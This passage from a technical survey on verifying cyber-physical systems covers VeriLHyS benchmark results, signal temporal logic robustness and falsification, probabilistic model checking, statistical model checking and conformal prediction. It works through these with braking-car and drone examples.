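Battista and colleagues tested the tool on ten families of models with 2 to 10 continuous variables, on a 12-core computer with 32 GB of memory. They limited each run to one hour, or ten hours for the navigation model.

| Model | Variables | Locations | Regions added by hand | Time | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 1 | 0 | 13 s | 1 of 1 |
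| Overtaking car, basic regions | 4 | 3 | 0 | 27 s | 1 of 3 |
| Overtaking car, more regions | 4 | 3 | 0 | 151 s | 3 of 3 |
| Nonlinear circular motion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 s | 0 of 2 |
| Nonlinear circular motion | 2 | 1 | 11 | 178–428 s | 2 of 2 |
| Vehicle drivetrain | 10 | 4 | 0 | 100–117 s | 1 of 2 |
| Navigation | 4 | 25 | 14 | 6.8 hours | 1 of 1 |

In the second run on the overtaking car, the tool generated additional regions itself by computing where jumps would take the existing ones. For the circular motion and the navigation model, it depended on regions that people had supplied, so the description "fully automated" is accurate for only some of the models.

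Running time also rises quickly with model size. In one family of models, increasing the number of locations from 4 to 16 raised the time from 109 s to 1,540 s, and the more precise setting reached the one-hour limit with fewer locations. For the navigation model, nearly 98 per cent of the time went into the final model checking. The tool had added 222 constraints to the formula, some of them thousands of symbols long, whereas in ordinary LTL model checking the formula is short and the difficulty comes from the model. Across the benchmarks, running time follows the size of these constraints more closely than the number of regions.

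The results probably make the tool look stronger than it is, since Battista and colleagues chose successful cases for the paper and put the unsolved ones on the project's website. They attribute most failures to certificate searches that find nothing useful and to reachable sets that are too coarse, especially with many variables or long time limits. They state that every listed property was proved in at least one setting, but their detailed results for a nonlinear control model include a proof of only one of its two properties.

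No other tool has yet been run on the same problems. To allow comparison, *SpaceEx Hybrid Models with LTL Properties* (Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri, 2026) proposes a benchmark suite for ARCH-COMP. The suite consists of the ten families and a variant of the overtaking car, in a SpaceEx format extended to include LTL formulas.

The overtaking car approaches an obstacle, changes lane 50 m before it, starts moving back 60 m beyond it, and later meets the next one. The formula □◇Standard requires the car always to return eventually to normal driving, so it cannot get stuck halfway through the manoeuvre. The other formulas require it to stay out of unsafe areas around the obstacle and beyond the lanes. VeriLHyS can prove that the car always completes the manoeuvre eventually, but its format cannot express a deadline such as 10 s. Battista and colleagues suggest adding the timed operators of MTL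 and STL as a future extension.

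## Signal temporal logic and measuring how well a requirement is met

Engineers who test a car usually want to know how many metres it had to spare, which verifiers such as VeriLHyS do not measure. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) can express deadlines and predicates over measured quantities such as the gap. It also defines a number, called *robustness*, that measures how far a run is from changing its verdict. A short program can compute this number from one recorded run without a model of the car. Proving an STL formula for every run of a hybrid model is much harder, and existing proof methods cover only part of the language.

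### Predicates over signals

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced STL by combining MITL's operators with bounded time intervals and predicates on signal values. An STL predicate has the form f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ 0, where f is a function of the signals at one instant. For the 2 m requirement, f is the gap minus 2. Formulas combine predicates using "not", "and" and a timed "until", which can be used to define "always" and "eventually" as before.

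In a later article about circuits that mix analogue and digital signals, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal x that must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger rises, x must also settle between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL this is

□(|x| < 6) ∧ □(trigger rises → ◇<sub>[0,600]</sub> □<sub>[0,300]</sub> |x| < 1).

People often misread nested formulas like this one. As Donzé and Maler (2010) point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, the logic also can't compare values from different times, as in "the car is slower than it was a second ago", without an extra operator that shifts signals in time. This is because f uses the signals at a single instant. Someone also has to supply f, which is easy for a gap in metres but hard for a camera image.

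### A number instead of a verdict

A car that stops 2.01 m from the pedestrian and one that stops 10 m away both satisfy the requirement. The first result is worth much less, because sensors are noisy and the constants in a model are partly guesses. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore gave MTL formulas a numerical value, and Donzé and Maler restated the definition for STL. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. The rules are:

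| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f at t |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| φ → ψ | the larger of minus φ's robustness and ψ's robustness |
| □<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | the smallest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |
| ◇<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | the largest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |
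| φ U<sub>[a,b]</sub> ψ | for each t′ between t + a and t + b, the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's smallest robustness from t until t′; then the largest of these results |

For the braking car and the formula □(gap ≥ 2 m), the calculation is:

| Time since detection | Gap | Gap − 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 23 m |
| 0.5 s | 17.5 m | 15.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 6.25 m | 4.25 m |
| 2.5 s | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |

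The robustness is the smallest value, 0.5 m. If the brakes take hold 0.1 s later, the car travels another 1.5 m at full speed and stops 1 m from the pedestrian, so the robustness is −1.0 m.

By the main theorem about robustness, if a trace has nonzero robustness r, any other trace gets the same verdict as long as each predicate's f always differs from its original value by less than |r|. This holds because the minimum or maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change in those numbers, so errors in the predicates don't grow as they are combined into the robustness of the whole formula. In the car example, if the gap sensor's error stays below 0.5 m, the true gap also meets the requirement. A robustness of exactly 0 gives no such protection.

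The number can be smaller than the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that is always 0 and a formula that requires it always to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Any signal that stays between −2 and 2 satisfies the formula, so the true margin is 2. But 0 is only 1 away from the nearest edge of each range, and the number is the larger of these two distances, which is 1. They prove that the number equals the true margin for satisfied formulas built only from predicates, "and" and "always", such as the 2 m formula.

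### Deadlines, units, bad moments and gaps between samples

Robustness in this sense does not account for margins in time. The braking car slows to 1 m/s about 2.37 s after detection and stops at 2.5 s. The formulas ◇<sub>[0,2.5]</sub>(speed ≤ 1 m/s) and ◇<sub>[0,60]</sub>(speed ≤ 1 m/s) both have a robustness of 1 m/s, although the car meets the first deadline narrowly and the second easily. Donzé and Maler also define *time robustness*, which is how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. It is 0.13 s for the first formula and, if the car stays at rest, nearly 58 s for the second.

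Another problem is that robustness depends on the choice of units. Suppose the car must also keep its heading within 0.1 radians of the lane's direction, and its largest deviation is 0.04. The margins are 0.5 m for the gap and 0.06 radians for the heading, so the rule for "and" returns 0.06. In degrees, the heading margin is 3.4, so the rule returns the gap's margin of 0.5 instead. Fainekos and Pappas measure each margin as a distance between states, so that rewriting an inequality doesn't change the margin, but someone then has to define that distance, including how many metres to treat as equal to one radian. One fix is to divide each margin by its sensor's largest error. If these errors are 0.25 m and 0.02 radians, the scaled margins are 2 and 3. The robustness is then 2, which means that it would take an error of twice the sensor's maximum to change the verdict.

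A single bad instant can also determine the robustness of a whole trace. If the gap falls to 1.9 m for a tenth of a second in one run and for a whole minute in another, both have a robustness of −0.1 m. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, call this *locality*, and call the similar effect in which one part of a formula hides the others *masking*. Several proposed repairs replace the smallest value with some kind of average. In the version they use, the value of an "and" is roughly the geometric mean of the margins if all of them are positive. Otherwise it is minus the root mean square of the violations, with satisfied parts counted as 0. Margins of 0.5 and 3 give about 1.22, and −1 and 3 give about −0.71, so the sign is still correct. However, the value no longer bounds the disturbance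 that the verdict can withstand. A change of just over 0.5 is enough to violate the first example, even though its value is 1.22.

The last problem is that computers store samples, and a signal can violate a requirement between them. In the extreme case, a formula such as □<sub>[1,2]</sub> p is true simply because no sample falls between 1 and 2 s. Fainekos and Pappas solve this with a bound on how much the signal can change from one sample to the next. The gap closes at no more than 15 m/s, so it can change by 1.5 m between samples 0.1 s apart, which is more than the margin of 0.5 m. With samples 0.03 s apart, it can change by only 0.45 m, so the requirement also holds between samples. For formulas with deadlines, their method also tightens the time intervals and requires samples dense enough for every interval to contain one. Uzun and Açıkmeşe, who plan motions rather than check recordings,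 add variables to the equations of motion that accumulate margins and violations continuously, so a violation between two grid points is still counted.

### Monitoring one run

A runtime monitor computes robustness from the bottom of the formula upwards. It first computes f for each predicate from the recorded signals, then applies the rules to each larger part of the formula. This takes about as much computation as a true-or-false check. For the 2 m formula, the monitor only has to store the smallest margin so far. State explosion does not occur because the monitor evaluates only the run it is reading.

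*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) deals with monitoring while the system is still running. At 1.5 s after detection, the smallest margin so far is 4.25 m. The final robustness can be lower than that but not higher, so a monitor can report 4.25 m as an upper limit before there is a verdict, when a true-or-false monitor would have nothing to report.

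### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification uses robustness to direct the search for a counterexample. The usual loop has five steps:

1. Describe the input by a few numbers. For an input that varies over time, these can be its values at evenly spaced moments, which the tool joins with a smooth curve.
2. Simulate the system with that input.
3. Compute the robustness of the resulting trace.
4. If it is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
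5. Otherwise, let an optimiser choose a new input and return to step 2.

Suppose the braking delay d can be up to 0.6 s. The robustness is then 8 − 15d metres. A first run with a delay of 0.2 s gives 5 m and a second with 0.4 s gives 2 m, which suggests trying longer delays. A third run with 0.55 s gives −0.25 m, which violates the requirement, so the search ends. With true-or-false verdicts, the first two runs would both have passed, and their results would not have directed the optimiser towards longer delays.

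The choice of robustness measure affects the search. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) reports experiments with simulated annealing, an optimisation method that sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a local minimum. The experiments included 100 trials for each combination of system, formula and measure. A partly linear version of one robustness measure seemed to be better than the original at settling on a minimum, although it was not designed for this.

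ARCH-COMP has a falsification category, in which each tool tries every problem ten times. The results list how many attempts found a counterexample and how many simulations the successful ones needed. Computing time isn't scored, because simulations use the most resources. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses problems from the 2025 edition, the latest then available, to study language models as falsification tools. The scores fairly measure how efficiently a tool finds faults. But if all ten attempts fail, the system may be correct or the tool may have searched in the wrong place.

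A search guided by robustness can still miss a violation. Suppose a software fault adds half a second to the braking delay, but only at speeds between 13.37 and 13.38 m/s, where it causes the car to hit the pedestrian. A tool that tries 100 random speeds between 5 and 15 m/s will miss the fault about nine times out of ten. An optimiser may miss it too, because robustness falls steadily as speed rises outside the faulty range, which leads the search to 15 m/s, where it stops with a robustness of 0.5 m. However many runs a tool tries, failing to find a counterexample proves nothing about the runs it hasn't tried. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can bound the probability of a violation if the sampled runs are representative, but they can't prove that a violation will never occur.

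Simulations can prove that a requirement holds if there is also a proven bound on how far apart neighbouring runs can get. *Temporal logic verification using simulation* combines such a bound with robustness to verify a continuous system from finitely many runs. For the braking car, one run can be enough. With a delay of 0.25 s, the robustness is 4.25 m. Changing the delay by up to 0.25 s changes the gap by at most 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 m at any moment, which is less than 4.25 m, so every delay from 0 to 0.5 s is safe. Fainekos and Pappas, in *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, extend the idea to linear systems with uncertain parameters. This method would not help with the software fault, where a tiny change in speed changes the stopping distance by more than 6 m, so no useful bound exists.

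### Planning and training with robustness

A controller can also try to make robustness as large as possible. If the equations of motion and the predicates are linear, one method is *mixed-integer programming*, which optimises a linear objective when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The planner divides the next few seconds into steps and treats the control inputs at each step as unknowns. "Always" is easy, as it only adds an inequality for each step. "Or" and "eventually" are harder, because the solver has to choose which part to make true. For each option it gets a *binary variable* z, which can only be 0 or 1, and the constraint

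f ≥ ρ − M(1 − z),

where M is a very large number and ρ is the robustness to maximise. If z = 1, the predicate must hold with a margin of ρ. If z = 0, the constraint has no effect. A further constraint requires at least one z to be 1.

The binary variables add up quickly. To stay outside a rectangular obstacle, a robot must be to its left, to its right, in front of it or behind it, which takes four binary variables per step. A 20-step plan therefore needs 80, and there are 4<sup>20</sup>, or about a trillion, ways to choose a side at every step. Solvers can rule out most of these without trying them, but Uzun and Açıkmeşe note that the worst-case amount of computation rises steeply with the number of binary variables. Planners therefore often replan over short horizons, as Wongpiromsarn's did for urban driving. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) note in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*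 that a short horizon can produce short-sighted plans, while a long one can take too much computation.

Gradient methods avoid binary variables by improving a plan in small steps. Standard robustness suits them badly because its value usually depends on one predicate at one instant, so the gradient contains no information about the rest of the plan. Many researchers have replaced the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, but these can have the wrong sign when the true robustness is close to 0. The averaged measure from Uzun and Açıkmeşe is smooth and keeps the correct sign on a grid of time steps. They demonstrate their continuous-time version on a point mass and on a simulated quadrotor that can move and turn in all directions. Gradient methods can still get stuck, so a plan may exist even when they fail to find one.

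If no model is available, a controller can learn by trial and error, with robustness as its reward. Standard *reinforcement learning* assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, but robustness depends on the whole run. Bozkurt and colleagues tested this with a task in which a robot's position x must first exceed 3 and then fall below −3. After each visit to either region, x must return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps, and it must never leave the range from −6 to 6. A controller that knows only that x = 0 can't tell which regions the robot has already visited.

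They translate the formula into a *reward machine*, here an automaton with clocks that supplies memory and rewards. A visit to a target region starts a clock for the 30-step deadline. The learner receives a list of the active clocks and the automaton's locations along with its normal observations, and it earns a reward while the automaton is in an accepting location. A predicate near its threshold counts as partly true, so margins also matter. In one example, the target is the region within 1 of position 4, and position 3.1, which is only 0.1 inside the region, counts as 0.6 true.

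The experiments cover five simulated systems, from a cart that balances a pole to a robotic hand, with 400,000 training steps each. They compare the reward machine with learners that received robustness as their reward and had either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or a neural network with its own memory. Without the 30-step deadline, the reward machine soon reached a satisfaction rate of 100 per cent, and the other learners matched it on only one of the five systems. With the deadline, the other learners did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible rate. This is good evidence that the form of the memory matters, but the other learners were general-purpose methods, and every requirement concerned a single position signal.

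Bozkurt and colleagues chose to have their learner maximise the probability of satisfying the requirement rather than the average robustness. If nine runs violate a requirement by 0.1 m and a tenth satisfies it with 10 m to spare, the average robustness is a comfortable 0.91 m, although 90 per cent of the runs fail. They prove that a controller with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but they don't prove this for a controller that scores slightly less. The machine's memory is also limited. In the experiments, its list had room for 50 entries, and the machine treats any further deadline as a failure.

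### Proving an STL formula for every run

Robustness describes one trace, but a proof has to cover every trace the model can produce. The 2 m requirement is an STL formula, so verifying STL is at least as hard as verifying safety, which is undecidable for affine hybrid automata. Reachable sets can prove "always" formulas, as they did for the 2 m gap. "Eventually" formulas are harder to prove this way because different runs may satisfy them at different times. With delays between 0 and 0.5 s, every run of the braking car has a gap between 10 and 12 m at some point, but the runs are never all in that range at the same moment. A check for a moment when the whole reachable set lies in that range would therefore fail, even though the property is true.

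Deductive proof can handle some of these formulas. Ahmad and Jeannin (2021), in *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems*, combine a fragment of STL with differential dynamic logic. In their logic, the statement that the car is moving at no more than 7.5 m/s between 1 and 2 s after the brakes take hold is

v = 15 → [{v′ = −7.5 & v ≥ 0}] □<sub>[1,2]</sub> (v ≤ 7.5).

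The square brackets again cover all runs, and the box covers the time interval within each run. Each run must last at least until the end of the interval. One way to prove the formula is to add a clock t and show that v = 15 − 7.5t throughout the braking. In Ahmad and Jeannin's own example, a car starts to skid, and its wheels must slow down enough between 1 and 5 s after its traction control switches on. They prove that their rules are sound and relatively complete. Relative completeness means that the rules are enough to prove every true formula if the prover can already settle a more basic class of questions.

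The fragment has "always" and "eventually" with time bounds, but no "until", and a formula can't place one temporal operator directly inside another. The requirement □(detected → ◇<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> braking) isn't allowed because it puts "eventually" inside "always". A monitor can check it on any recorded run, but an engineer has to reformulate it before proving it for all runs in this logic. One way is to add a clock to the model that starts at detection, then prove that the car never waits to brake with the clock above 0.5 s.

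## Probabilistic temporal logic and statistical guarantees

Every proof about the braking car so far starts when the car detects the pedestrian, but a camera-based detector sometimes misses a person in plain view. A model that allows one miss usually also allows any number of misses in a row. The verifier then reports that the car does not always keep its 2 m gap, whether the detector misses one frame in ten or one in a billion. Designers therefore often require a property to hold with probability at least p rather than always. This requires a model with probabilities that someone has to justify.

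### Markov chains and PCTL

A *Markov chain* is a state-transition system in which the probability of each transition depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, so the car covers 1.5 m between frames, and the pedestrian comes into view 31 m ahead. The first five frames show the pedestrian at 31, 29.5, 28, 26.5 and 25 m. If the car detects the pedestrian in any of these frames, it stops at least 2.5 m away. If it first detects the pedestrian in the sixth frame, it stops only 1 m away, and if it fails to detect the pedestrian in all six, it hits them.

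A chain for this needs three states, and each step is one frame:

| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| Clear (no pedestrian in view) | Searching with probability 0.001, otherwise Clear |
| Searching (in view, not yet detected) | Detected with probability 0.9, otherwise Searching |
| Detected | Detected |

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994, replaces the "on every path" and "on some path" of CTL with a probability. The formula P<sub>≥p</sub>[ψ] holds in a state if the traces from that state that satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p. Temporal operators can have a step limit, so the detection requirement is

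P<sub>≥1</sub>[□(searching → P<sub>≥0.9999</sub>[◇<sub>≤5</sub> detected])].

To check the inner part, let x<sub>k</sub> be the probability of a detection within k frames, starting from Searching. Then x₀ = 0, and

x<sub>k</sub> = 0.9 + 0.1 × x<sub>k−1</sub>,

because the next frame either detects the pedestrian or leaves k − 1 frames to try. This gives 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and finally 0.99999. All five frames miss with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, so the requirement holds. The probability of a collision, which takes six misses, is one in a million.

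Without the step limit, the probability of eventual detection is 1. The corresponding CTL formula is false in Searching because there is a trace with endless misses, but that trace has probability 0. Probabilities can therefore rule out endless runs, as fairness constraints did for the braking controller.

### When misses come together

The figure of 0.00001 depends on each miss being independent of the others. Suppose instead that one pedestrian in a hundred wears dark clothes against a dark background and the detector misses them in every frame, while it detects everyone else with probability 10/11 per frame. The average rate is 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9, as before, so a test on single frames of different people could not distinguish this detector from the first one. But the probability that five frames all miss is now

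0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)⁵ ≈ 0.010006,

about a thousand times higher. After four misses, the fifth frame also misses with a probability of about 99 per cent, not 10.

A Markov chain can represent this if the engineer splits Searching into one state for pedestrians visible to the detector and another for those who aren't. But the engineer has to know about the cause first, and glare, dirt on the lens and parked vans each need further states.

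### Adding choices

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds actions to a Markov chain. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. A *policy* chooses the actions, possibly based on the full history so far. Fixing the policy leaves chance as the only source of variation in the system's behavior.

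If the actions belong to the environment, the verifier computes the lowest probability of success over all policies, so that its result holds whatever the environment does. If they belong to the controller, it looks for the highest. Suppose the car can run either a quick detector, which takes one frame and misses with probability 0.1, or a slow one, which takes two frames and misses with probability 0.005. Misses are independent again. *Value iteration* works backwards from the deadline. For each number of frames left, it multiplies the miss probability of each detector by the best result for the frames that remain afterwards:

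| Frames left | Miss probability, quick detector next | Miss probability, slow detector next | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | quick |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | slow |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | either |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.000025 | slow |
| 5 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000025 | either |

The best policy misses the pedestrian once in 400,000 cases, compared with once in 100,000 for the quick detector alone. It must track how many frames remain, because neither detector is always the better choice.

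Each round of value iteration goes through every transition of the model once, and a property with a limit of k steps takes k rounds. Without a limit, the values approach the right answer but may never reach it, so simple implementations stop when the values hardly change, which can give a badly wrong result. If a detector succeeds only once in ten million frames, the first round changes the value by 0.0000001, and a tool that stops at changes below 0.000001 would report that the probability of eventually detecting the object is near 0 when it is 1. Newer algorithms avoid this by computing a lower and an upper bound and stopping when the two are close.

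PCTL model checking of MDPs takes time polynomial in the size of the model. For LTL formulas, the time is still polynomial in the model but doubly exponential in the formula because, as in synthesis, the automaton for the formula has to be deterministic. A more expressive requirement therefore takes longer to check here than in ordinary model checking, although the number of states is again usually the main obstacle.

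Storm and PRISM are the most prominent tools for probabilistic model checking, according to a talk recorded in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues' record of a 2024 seminar. Both handle Markov chains and MDPs, check PCTL and LTL formulas, and compute expected values such as the average time to finish a task. They can process models with millions of states, and decision diagrams sometimes allow far larger ones if the model has a regular structure. In another talk at the seminar, Clemens Dubslaff described a reliability analysis of more than 10<sup>10</sup> variants of an aircraft velocity controller, which took less than two hours on a standard computer.

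Azaiez and colleagues report a noticeable increase in probabilistic verification of robots, although the 2019 survey has no separate count to compare with theirs.

An MDP policy requires the controller to observe the current state, but a car can't observe a hidden pedestrian. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues place *partially observable* MDPs, in which the controller has incomplete information about the state, one step above MDPs in their sequence of increasingly expressive models. The added expressiveness makes analysis harder, because no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability when there is no time limit.

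### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

A measured detection rate of 0.9 is only an estimate, so an *interval MDP* gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the verifier assumes the worst values in those ranges. If the detection rate is between 0.85 and 0.95, the probability that the detector misses in all five frames is at most 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.000076, so the car still meets its requirement of 0.9999. If the rate could be as low as 0.8, the worst case would be 0.00032 and the proof would fail.

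Probability intervals add little computation to value iteration, which needs only one extra calculation for each state. The tool first gives every possible next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the next states, starting with the worst and filling each to its maximum.

The verifier may pick a different detection rate in every frame, so the result also covers some dependence between misses, as long as the rate stays within the interval whatever happened in earlier frames. With the dark-clothed pedestrians, the rate falls below 1 per cent after four misses, so a result based on an interval from 0.85 to 0.95 would not hold.

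### Probability in STL

Probabilistic versions of STL differ in where they put the probability. In a version that Dorsa Sadigh and Ashish Kapoor proposed in 2016, each predicate must hold with at least a given probability. Suppose the gap sensor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. For the true gap to be at least 2 m with probability 0.99, the measured gap must be at least 2 + 2.33 × 0.2 ≈ 2.47 m. The braking car's 2.5 m is just enough. The condition on the measured gap is again a simple inequality, so a planner can use it like an ordinary STL predicate.

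However, a probability of 0.99 at each moment doesn't guarantee 0.99 for the whole run. With 25 samples and independent errors, the probability that all of them meet the requirement could be as low as 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78. To guarantee 0.99 for the run, a planner can divide the permitted failure probability of 0.01 equally among the samples, so that the requirement must hold at each one with probability at least 0.9996. The measured gap then has to be at least 2.67 m, which the braking car doesn't achieve.

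The alternative is to attach the probability to the whole formula, as in "with probability at least 0.99, the gap is always at least 2 m". Designers usually want this guarantee, but it is harder to compute because errors at different moments interact.

### Estimating a probability from simulations

*Statistical model checking* estimates such a probability from simulated runs. A monitor checks the formula on each of n independent runs, and the fraction that satisfy it, p̂, is the estimate of the true probability p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance of a large error:

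Prob(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>.

For this chance to be at most δ, the number of runs has to satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) takes 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. By the same formula, 738 frames of different pedestrians are enough to estimate a detection rate to within 0.05. An engineer could obtain the interval from 0.85 to 0.95 this way.

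The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states, so a hybrid automaton with 50 variables needs no more runs than the three-state chain. The requirement can be any formula that a monitor can evaluate on a finite run. Statistical model checking thus avoids most of the tradeoff between expressiveness and scalability, but its result is only probably correct.

Precision is expensive, however. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the number of runs to 1.84 million. For very rare failures, it is better to count runs without any failure. If the failure rate is f, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.000001, this drops to 0.05 at

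n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,995,731.

About three million runs without a failure therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. If a single run fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. Three million braking manoeuvres of 2.5 s each would take 87 days of continuous driving, though simulators can run many at once.

These figures describe the simulator. If it draws each missed detection independently, three million runs will confirm the collision rate of about one in a million with high confidence, but the result will be wrong for a detector that can't detect dark clothes. The method also needs a fixed policy to choose the actions, because a simulator can't run an MDP without one.

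### Conformal prediction

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system fails, but a monitor in a moving car must detect whether the current run is about to fail. The monitor can use a learned model to predict the rest of the run and compute the robustness of the prediction. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns such a prediction into a bound with a known error rate. Lindemann, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend it for systems with learned components because it scales to complex systems and is easy to understand.

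The method needs K earlier runs that the predictor was not trained on. For each run, the engineer subtracts the true robustness from the predicted robustness, so a large value means the prediction was too high. The engineer then sorts the K values from smallest to largest and sets the bound C to the value in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted failure probability. The true robustness of a new run is at least the predicted robustness minus C, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the predicted margin is 0.5 m and C is 0.3 m, the car's true margin will be at least 0.2 m with probability at least 1 − δ.

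The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the old runs and the new one would be equally likely in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 errors, whatever their distribution and however bad the predictor is. A bad predictor just produces a large C. The method needs at least 19 earlier runs for δ = 0.05 and 999,999 for δ = 10⁻⁶.

Exchangeability fails if the deployed system behaves differently from the one that produced the data. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, enlarge C to allow for such differences, provided the statistical distance between the old and new runs stays within a set limit. They tested this on simulated drones, with a reference speed of 6 in the earlier flights and 5.9 in the test flights. One drone in a swarm of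 five had to stay at least 10 m above the ground, avoid 14 obstacles and reach its goal by time step 120. The monitor predicted the outcome from the first 50 steps, and the target was a bound that holds for at least 80 per cent of flights.

In each of 50 repetitions, Zhao and colleagues used 500 earlier flights and 100 test flights. With the enlarged bound, coverage (the share of test flights for which the bound held) centred above 80 per cent. In a second experiment, which also required the drones to stay in contact with an observer, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target.

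This protection makes the bound much more conservative. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 401st smallest of the 500 errors. Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance between the old and new flights at 0.172, and their formula then selects the 487th. If the distance reaches the permitted failure probability, here 0.2, the method gives no bound. A speed change of less than 2 per cent therefore brought the distance close to that limit, and the method could not have given a bound for a target of 90 per cent. The distance estimate also came partly from the test flights, which would not be available before a real deployment.

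*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a safety override that takes over when the lower bound on robustness is negative. A negative bound means only that the monitor can't rule out a violation at the chosen confidence, so a large C leads to many unnecessary interventions.

A statistical guarantee also depends on what counts as one run. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) calibrates predictions from camera images and assumes exchangeability between whole episodes, not between frames, so misses within an episode may depend on each other. But the guarantee is an average over all episodes, so a bound that holds for 99 per cent of them could fail in every episode with a pedestrian in dark clothes.

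### What a learner can guarantee

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about how many trials are enough when a learner tries actions in an MDP with unknown probabilities to maximise the probability of satisfying a formula. The usual standard is a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, which requires the learned policy to be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of trials polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL objective has such a guarantee for all MDPs only if it is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trace satisfies it.

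The reason is easiest to see with a robot facing two stiff doors. Each push opens a door with a small unknown probability p. One door leads to the charger and the other to a room with no way out, and the robot doesn't know which is which. The objective is ◇charger. The best policy pushes the right door until it opens and succeeds with probability 1, while pushing the wrong one always ends in failure. If N trial pushes open neither door, which happens with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, the robot can only guess, and half of the guesses are wrong. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ, it needs

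N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, that is 230 pushes if p = 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown and could be smaller still, no number of pushes chosen in advance is enough. The same problem arises with "never enter the room with no way out".

The finitary objective "reach the charger within 100 steps" removes the difficulty. If p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most that amount. If p is large enough to matter, a reasonable number of pushes will open a door. Switching to LTLf is not enough on its own, because its traces are finite but may have no known maximum length.

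Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on a similar problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Their theorem covers the worst case over all environments, so a designer who knows more about the environment can do better. If p is known to be at least 0.01, for example, 230 pushes are enough for the two doors.

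Another option is to change the objective by *discounting*, which makes later success count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, success after 100 steps is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and events in the distant future hardly affect the total. Yang and colleagues conjectured that such objectives have PAC guarantees. In 2023, Rajeev Alur and colleagues showed how to turn one discounted form of LTL into an ordinary discounted reward, for which PAC guarantees exist.

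But the best policy for the discounted objective may not be the best one for the original formula. Suppose a safe route always reaches the charger after 100 steps, and a risky one reaches it after 10 steps half of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route has a value of 0.37 and the risky one 0.45, so the learner should choose the risky route. With a factor of 0.999, the values are 0.90 and 0.50, and the safe route is better. A factor closer to 1 makes the discounted objective match the formula more closely, but it also gives distant outcomes more weight, so learning requires more data.

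Abhinav Verma presented *eventual discounting* at the seminar that Jansen and colleagues recorded. The method is meant to find policies that satisfy the formula with the highest achievable probability. It discounts only when the run makes progress towards satisfying the formula, not at every step, so it doesn't penalise a safe route for being long, which removes the bias towards risky shortcuts. For the two doors, however, it ranks policies exactly as the original objective does, so the number of pushes needed still has no upper limit.

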